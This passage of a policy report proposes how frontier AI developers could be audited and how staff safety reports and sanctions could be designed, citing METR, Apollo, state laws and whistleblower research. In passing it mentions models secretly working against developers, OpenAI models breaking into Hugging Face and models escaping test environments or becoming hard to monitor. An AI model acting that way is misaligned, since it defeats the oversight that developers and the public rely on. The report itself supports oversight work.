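| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Sloppy practice and selective reporting in the areas examined | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
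| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced, and stress that the costs are very uncertain. They set the dates for levels 3 and 4 on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. The audit of the monitoring claim would fit best at level 2, because it compares a stated policy with what staff do but would probably miss a determined cover-up.

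OpenAI's pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood. Anthropic announced a larger arrangement in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and broadly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that no other assessor has these terms. Groups on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

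| | OpenAI pilot | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, documentation and some technical staff | Internal tools and systems, much as for Anthropic's risk teams |
| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessments, without prior approval |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | Limited to categories such as customer data and model architecture |
| May the assessors disclose what kind of material was removed? | Not independently | Yes, and they may say whether they agree |

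OpenAI received the full 61-page report and said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Internal auditors could do this because they remain at the company after outside reviewers leave.

The four agreements that OpenAI announced in November cover specific topics. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work is useful, but none of it checks whether managers act on warnings from their staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that such gaps can lead readers to draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company, even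 when auditors are right about the part they examined.

#### The White House accord and the laws

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In December the signatories agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, they are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They promised only to "aim" for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

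An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are most of what an audit system needs. But an internal team that reports to the head of research would not count as internal audit.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, provides for outside audits. A second Californian bill, SB 813, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a state-accredited private body. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, but Gizmodo reported in September that the governor had signed it. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private bodies of this kind. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire such bodies, which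 would have to be licensed.

### Too few auditors

Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell replied that banks get teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. He expects the six people to spend most of their time keeping up, because having an employee's access also means having as much to read as an employee.

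A small team can't audit everything, but it can test a few important claims thoroughly if it chooses them itself and says what it left out. Most of the work in an audit of monitoring calls for people who can reconcile lists and trace alerts, and banks and technology companies already employ many of them. AI specialists, who are scarce, could join for the parts that need them. Brundage and colleagues would let people who recently left a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but not lead an audit.

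There is a shortage of independent evaluators qualified to test the models themselves, so the EU Code excuses developers from using one if they have searched and found none. The exemption is reasonable for now, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore says that assessors should have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, appears to fail the first condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group,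 and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, although companies give it access and free use of their models. This removes the financial pressure to please a developer, but METR still faces pressure because a developer can decline to invite it back.

There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants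 then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but a regulator or an industry fund could use the same arrangement for audits of AI developers.

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This would work best for moderate accidents, because an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit and so has little reason to care how far the damage from a catastrophe exceeds that limit.

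Someone also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026) makes this point about the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*. Her company sells AI assurance and could gain from accreditation rules, but Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the Enron scandal.

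### Leaks of model designs

Developers worry that assessors will carry their secrets to a competitor, particularly since the same few groups work for several of them. A company can reduce this risk by supervising assessors on site, as in OpenAI's pilot. According to CNA, staff accompanied both researchers, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises. Companies can also limit the time and volume of access, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo read the private reasoning of two earlier models.

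Anthropic can remove certain details of model architecture from METR's publications. Such limits do harm when the confidential detail is itself the safety problem, as with the less readable designs that worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers.

Internal auditors could assess a confidential model design better than anyone else, because they can examine it without taking it out of the company. They could report to the board whether the design makes the model harder to monitor. An outside assessor could then check how the auditors reached their conclusion and publish an opinion on their method without describing the design.

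## How should reporting channels and sanctions be designed for AI developers?

A worker who believes an AI system is dangerous may be too afraid to report it. If the worker does report it, the warning can stall with the first manager who hears it, with an investigator who answers to the person accused, or in a queue where nobody has to reply. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. For example, an anonymous hotline does little for an engineer if the head of research reads the messages and decides which ones matter.

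| Where a report can stop | Rule that would move it on | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| First manager | An independent director gets a copy at once | Partly: California requires quarterly reports to directors |
| Investigator | Independent directors choose the investigator | Yes, in many company inquiries |
| No reply | A missed deadline sends the report to the next recipient | Deadlines exist in law; automatic forwarding is a proposal |
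| Company boundary | Named outsiders may receive technical secrets | Yes, in American intelligence agencies |
| Leak inquiry | An independent director approves searches of people who recently raised concerns | Proposal |
| Worker's fear | Random inspections, randomised surveys, escrows | One field experiment and one small escrow service |

### Getting a report to the board

California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, but these can come too late. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face only weeks after they reached the internet. With a faster channel, an independent director, or a lawyer who works only for the directors, would receive a copy of every report as soon as an engineer sends it. Managers would receive it at the same time so that they could fix the problem themselves, as they should in most cases.

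The directors also need somebody who can judge a technical claim. Schuett suggests that internal auditors act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, take the case to the board and advise the worker on other steps, though he concedes that auditors don't usually do this. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) proposes that an ethics board independent of management do the job. Its members could help only if staff trusted them and knew they were committed to protecting whistleblowers, and if at least one member had relevant experience. Auditors look like the better choice, because they can already demand logs, whereas an ethics board might have to ask the accused manager for them.

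Written promises give staff little information about how reporting channels work. Microsoft's safety framework lets employees report concerns through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that passage and scores Microsoft at 75% for its speak-up culture. The passage does not specify who reads the reports, which an engineer would want to know.

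When a report accuses a senior executive, the independent directors should choose the investigator, pay her from their own budget and give staff a confidential way to reach her. In OpenAI's inquiry into Altman's brief removal, employees apparently had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post article cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. If a report accuses the directors too, someone outside the board has to appoint the investigator, such as a retired judge whom the company named in advance.

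European law allows three months for a full reply, which is nearly a whole product cycle at a leading AI developer. A stricter timetable might allow one day to acknowledge an urgent report, three days to decide whether the activity may continue and 30 days to explain the outcome. The exact limits are a matter of judgement and are less important than what happens after a missed deadline. If the system automatically forwards the report to the next recipient, a manager cannot stop it by doing nothing and has to put a decision in writing.

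### Who may hear a technical secret?

American intelligence agencies have dealt for decades with the problem of how employees can report concerns that involve secret information. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an "urgent concern" can take classified information to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members may see classified material.

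The arrangement nearly failed in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and the committees received it within weeks. An AI developer could copy that safeguard by letting its chief audit executive tell an outside body when management withholds a serious report.

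A developer could sort its information in advance, so that no researcher has to guess.

| Information | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| The concern itself, which control failed, when, and which managers knew | Any outside assessor or public body on a published list |
| Model architecture, unrepaired security holes, results of dangerous-capability tests | Named people at those bodies, cleared beforehand, through an approved encrypted tool |
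| Model weights, passwords, customers' data | Nobody off the premises; a cleared assessor can inspect them on site |

The middle row is the difficult one. Anthropic's written rule for METR excludes model architecture, which is a sensible default, but a researcher who thinks a new architecture makes a model impossible to monitor needs at least one outsider who is allowed to hear why. The list must also supplement the legal routes, since a company can't use its own policy to forbid a report that the law protects.

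*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's expert panel, says that a company's board or a designated government body could receive reports, and suggests that the state consider using existing regulators. It warns that covering contractors costs more because developers may need extra channels and legal arrangements. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that a government programme would work better if it paid rewards, protected whistleblowers, accepted anonymous reports, had enough staff and money, and advised people who were still deciding whether to report. The advice may matter most in AI, where a worker can lose her protection by writing to the wrong office. However, all the cases involve people who did speak up, so they provide less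 evidence about what would persuade others to do so.

### Keeping a leak inquiry from becoming retaliation

AI developers need to be able to investigate leaks. An employee who sends a competitor the design of an unreleased model should expect dismissal, even if she once filed a safety report. But a manager can use the same kind of investigation to get rid of a critic, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell afterwards whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for criticism.

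Most of the protection for people who raise safety concerns has to come before a leak investigation searches anyone's phone. The security team would write down what leaked and who had access to it, and start with the company's own access records. It would need an independent director's approval to search the phone of anyone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. The director could check a confidential list of these people, which the security team would never see. Jes Staley's attempt at Barclays to find out who wrote a letter about him would have failed at this stage.

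Before a dismissal, the company should tell the worker which information she mishandled and who received it. She can't answer a charge of "breaching policy" if she doesn't know which message it refers to. An independent reviewer could then compare her treatment with that of colleagues who did the same thing. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 employees discussed work with outsiders on an unapproved app, 10 of them had raised safety concerns, and the company dismisses three people, all from those 10. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of that would be

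(10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 1.2%

This wouldn't prove retaliation, because those three may have revealed more than the others. It would oblige the company to show that they had.

Outside checks shouldn't depend on one employee. Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed, worried that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ. A contract could require the company to name a new contact within days and keep the assessor's access unchanged until then. These rules are all proposals, and they would slow some genuine leak inquiries by a day or two.

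### Why acting only on reports can silence people

Anonymity doesn't protect a whistleblower when only one or two people could have known about the misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this situation mathematically in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014), published in its final version as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a manager may misbehave, one worker sees whether he does, and a board knows only what she tells it. The manager can't see her message, but he can see whether the board investigates him.

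If the board investigates a manager only after an employee reports him, an investigation proves to him that she talked. He can therefore threaten to wreck her career if one ever begins. He risks little by making the threat, because it works and he never has to carry it out. The board receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

They propose that the board also investigate some managers whom nobody has reported. An investigation is then weaker evidence that the worker reported the manager. The manager would sometimes have to punish a worker who had kept quiet, which takes effort and is risky for him. The worker also gains less by keeping quiet, because the board may investigate the manager anyway.

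What matters is the ratio λ, the chance of an investigation after a report divided by the chance without one. A worker who has seen misconduct will report it as long as the punishment she expects is no greater than

(λ × v₁ − v₀) ÷ (λ − 1)

Here v₁ is the value to her of an investigation if she reported the misconduct, and v₀ is its value if she stayed silent. The paper's example sets these at 4 and 1. If an investigation is twice as likely after a report, the manager must threaten a punishment above 7 to silence her, but if it is ten times as likely, a punishment above 4.3 is enough. Given the example's other payoffs, silencing her becomes worthwhile for him once λ passes about 9.7. The best policy is then to investigate half of the reported managers and about 5% of the others. The payoffs are invented, so companies should not copy these percentages.

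Acting on half of the reports is not enough when they concern a model that may be escaping its test environment. The board can act on every report if it also inspects more teams at random. Suppose a developer has 30 teams and receives reports about three of them.

| Policy | Inspections | Chance that an inspected team had a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect only after a report | 3 | 100% |
| Inspect 60% of reported teams and 20% of the others | 7.2 on average | 25% |
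| Inspect every reported team and a third of the others | 12 | 25% |

The last two policies give the worker equal cover, because λ is 3 in both. This reflects the paper's practical advice to first give people enough cover to complain, then investigate more while keeping the ratio constant. To provide this cover, the developer needs four times as many inspections as it would if it acted only on reports. Internal auditors already do some unannounced inspections, and those would count toward the total.

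Complaint totals also become more informative when the board raises both inspection rates by the same factor. In the model, any number of complaints under a single policy is consistent with any amount of misconduct, but if both rates rise this way, misconduct must fall by at least as much as complaints change. For example, if the share of teams with a complaint then drops from 12% to 8%, misconduct has fallen by at least four percentage points.

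The same protection also covers a worker who lies about an honest manager, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that it may end up "empowering the scoundrels". A report should therefore lead to an inspection and never directly to a punishment. This limits the harm from a false report to an unnecessary inspection and a short period of stress for the manager.

### Adding false complaints on purpose

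A survey can provide similar protection. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested one at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

Some workers, chosen at random, answered the survey normally. For others, the survey system recorded every "yes" as a yes and changed a fifth of the "no" answers to yes. The interviewers explained this beforehand. If a supervisor saw the records, a worker could say that the system had produced her complaint.

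| Complaint | Ordinary survey | Increase with random complaints added (after removing their effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical harassment nearly quadrupled. Boudreau and colleagues also tried having interviewers chat with workers to build trust, and leaving out questions that identified the worker's team, but neither had a clear, consistent effect.

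Two checks suggest that the increases did not arise simply because the explanation reassured or confused people. All workers also answered a fourth sensitive question with no random complaints added, and those who had heard the reassuring explanation were no more likely to say yes to it. To test for confusion, the researchers counted as "no" all the answers from the 8.8% of people who got at least one test question about the method wrong, and increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points remained. The evidence is weaker on false complaints, because the calculation assumes there were none and no one checked the complaints. The study also concerned harassment in one company, and nobody is known to have tried the method on safety concerns at an AI developer.

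An invented survey of 200 AI staff shows how to read the results. The question is whether a manager has told them to drop a safety concern in the past year. Suppose 20 people answer yes and 180 answer no, and the system turns 20% of the 180, or 36, into yes. The company records 56 complaints, of which 20, or about 36%, are genuine. It can't tell which ones, but it can recover the true rate from the total:

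(56 ÷ 200 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.10

So 10% of staff, or 20 people, meant to complain.

Chance makes the estimate less exact. If the system decides separately for each answer whether to change it to yes, the estimate will usually fall between 7 and 33 people. In the factories, the researchers fixed in advance which two of every ten answers would become yes whatever the worker said. If the AI company marks exactly 40 of its 200 answers in this way, the usual range narrows to between 16 and 24. But a leak of the list of marked answers would expose the people who really complained.

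This method suits a survey much better than it suits reporting a single urgent danger. If all six people in a research group answer no, there is still a 74% chance that the system records at least one yes. No board could stop a training run on that basis, and a yes doesn't show which model is involved or which control failed. Directors can use the survey to find large departments that have a problem with pressure, but they need a written report to learn about a specific danger.

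### Holding a report until another one matches it

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes another way to protect the first person who speaks. She leaves her allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if a set number of other people accuse the same person. She doesn't know whether she is the first, so she has less reason to fear being the only accuser. Later accusers don't know about earlier ones, so matching accounts are more credible than a series of complaints that follow a newspaper article.

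The danger of an escrow is that a report may never be matched with another. Suppose each person who knows about a problem has a 30% chance of depositing a report, and release requires two reports. If six people know, the chance of a release is 58%. If only two know, it is 9%, although the chance that at least one of them deposits a report is 51%. An escrow might then do harm if it attracts people who would otherwise have gone straight to the board. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want depositors to keep the right to complain alone at any time, and recommend escrows mainly where problems are underreported and several people are likely to know about them.

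In the factory survey, only 8% of teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment had a second. A rule that waited for two matching reports would have missed the other 92% of these teams. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it is based on only about seven workers per team and others may also have been harassed.

Technology workers can already use an escrow. Psst, a nonprofit based in Britain, offers free legal advice and runs an encrypted "safe", which it says is meant particularly for information about AI and unethical company practices. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, by Applied Social Media Lab, the Harvard group that helped to build the technology, describes the steps. The system checks that the depositor works at the company, then stores the report so that nobody can read it until enough others arrive about the same company and subject. *Nonprofit connects tech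 whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that Psst's staff still did the matching themselves in August 2025. Psst's co-founder told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the service received about 100 requests for help in its first year and that 55 employees used a trial version of the safe. These figures show demand, but not yet how many reports found a match or changed anything.

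An escrow for AI safety concerns should have a time limit. If no matching report arrives within, for example, a week, a lawyer could ask the depositor whether she wants to go ahead alone. The escrow should hold the concern without the technical secrets, because SB 53 doesn't list nonprofits among the recipients of a protected report. A worker who believes that a model is reaching the internet now shouldn't use an escrow.

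### Excusing mistakes and punishing concealment

Many dangerous events begin with an honest mistake, and the person who made it is often the first to notice. American aviation encourages that person to report it. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the FAA created a confidential reporting programme after a 1974 crash revealed how little people in aviation shared information. The FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers to send reports to NASA, which can't punish them. Under an earlier version, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA normally removed names from the reports within 72 hours.

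According to NASA, a pilot who reports can also avoid the penalty for breaking a rule if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had no other violation in the past five years, and the report arrives within 10 days. AOPA points out that the official finding of a violation still stands. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

Severe penalties normally give people a reason to hide a breach. With the waiver, they instead give pilots a reason to report a mistake, because reporting it spares them the whole penalty they would risk by hiding it.

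Airlines run similar programmes, and FAA's *AC 120-66C* notes that much of the safety data they produce would otherwise be unobtainable. European law applies the same idea, which it calls "just culture". Front-line staff aren't punished for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but they can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. After five years, the European Commission found that the law had brought more and better reports, but that the just-culture provisions were difficult to put into practice. The difficulty is understandable, since somebody has to decide whether a mistake was honest.

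At an AI developer, an engineer who forgets to reconnect a monitor and reports it within 10 days would face no penalty. If she edits the log to hide the gap, she would lose this waiver, and so would a manager who tells her to. An executive who hears about the gap and leaves it open to meet a launch date would not qualify either, because his decision is deliberate.

Removing names from reports would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because thousands of crews fly similar routes but few people work on any one AI experiment. The body that receives the reports would therefore have to delay some details or make them less specific when sharing lessons with other companies.

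### A ladder for repeat findings

A waiver for honest mistakes needs a firm response when the same weakness keeps coming back. The steps could rise as follows.

| Trigger | What follows | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | A named owner, a deadline and a later retest by the auditors | Owners and deadlines are standard audit practice |
| The same weakness again | The auditors describe it to the board in their own words, and the board withholds part of the pay of the owner and the executive above him | Banks have cut pay after misconduct; the automatic link to a repeat finding is a proposal |
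| A third time, or any concealment | The activity stops until an outsider has checked the repair, and an outside inquiry asks who let it continue | Nuclear regulators have kept plants shut; for AI developers it is a proposal |

In the invented example of the developer whose research group ran 40 workloads without monitoring, the auditors make the head of research computing responsible in September for fixing this within 30 days. In January they find 15 new workloads without monitoring, so the board withholds a quarter of that year's deferred shares from him and from the executive above him. If it happens again in April, the group may not run models with tools until an outside assessor has confirmed the repair, but the rest of the company can continue its work. A danger that could cause serious harm within days would lead to immediate suspension, even if there were no earlier findings.

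Besides being fairer, starting with mild sanctions may help keep reports informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show in a mathematical model that very heavy punishment can make accusations almost worthless as evidence and crime common. When the punishment far outweighs what the offender gains, each potential accuser pays more attention to whether others will accuse him too, and less to what she has seen. In the model, a smaller punishment is one of the remedies. An AI developer isn't a court, but if a first finding meant dismissal, auditors might also hesitate to write one.

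The ladder is weakest where several people share responsibility. Research may own the machines, security the alarms and a third team the passwords, and each can truthfully say that closing the gap required all three. The owner should therefore be the lowest-ranking manager who can give orders to all of them, even if that is an executive. Splitting the penalty equally works less well. If eight managers share a loss of $4 million, each risks only $500,000 and can hope that someone else will do the work. If an executive refused the owner the money or staff for the repair, the executive should lose the pay instead.

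A founder who controls the votes could cancel the ladder's final step. The company can make this harder by putting the ladder in its published safety framework. Under SB 53, ignoring a required suspension would then break the law, and any employee could report it. The founder could still rewrite the framework, but the company would have to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer, so the publicity would probably deter the founder more.

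Pay is awkward to withhold at a company whose shares aren't publicly traded, because the board can't be sure what they are worth and the executive may be unable to sell them for years. It is simpler to withhold a number of shares than a sum of money. If an executive is due 40,000 shares, the board can withhold a quarter of them, or 10,000, without knowing their price. It could also exclude him from the next share sale the company arranges for its staff. The rule should apply only to senior managers' unvested shares, because a company can use power over shares people have already earned against its critics, as OpenAI's old exit terms show. An executive with no shares and a token salary has nothing to withhold, so for him suspension is the first sanction on the ladder with any real effect.

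All of these steps depend on someone calling the second finding a repeat, and managers will press auditors to call it something else. A finding titled "Unmonitored research workloads" in September can become "Incomplete asset inventory" in January. Classifying findings by the control that failed, never by their title, guards against this. Any failure of the same control within two years would count as a repeat unless the chief audit executive signs a written reason why it doesn't. Each year an outside assessor could compare a sample of closed findings with new ones, with the titles covered, and tell the board which describe the same problem.
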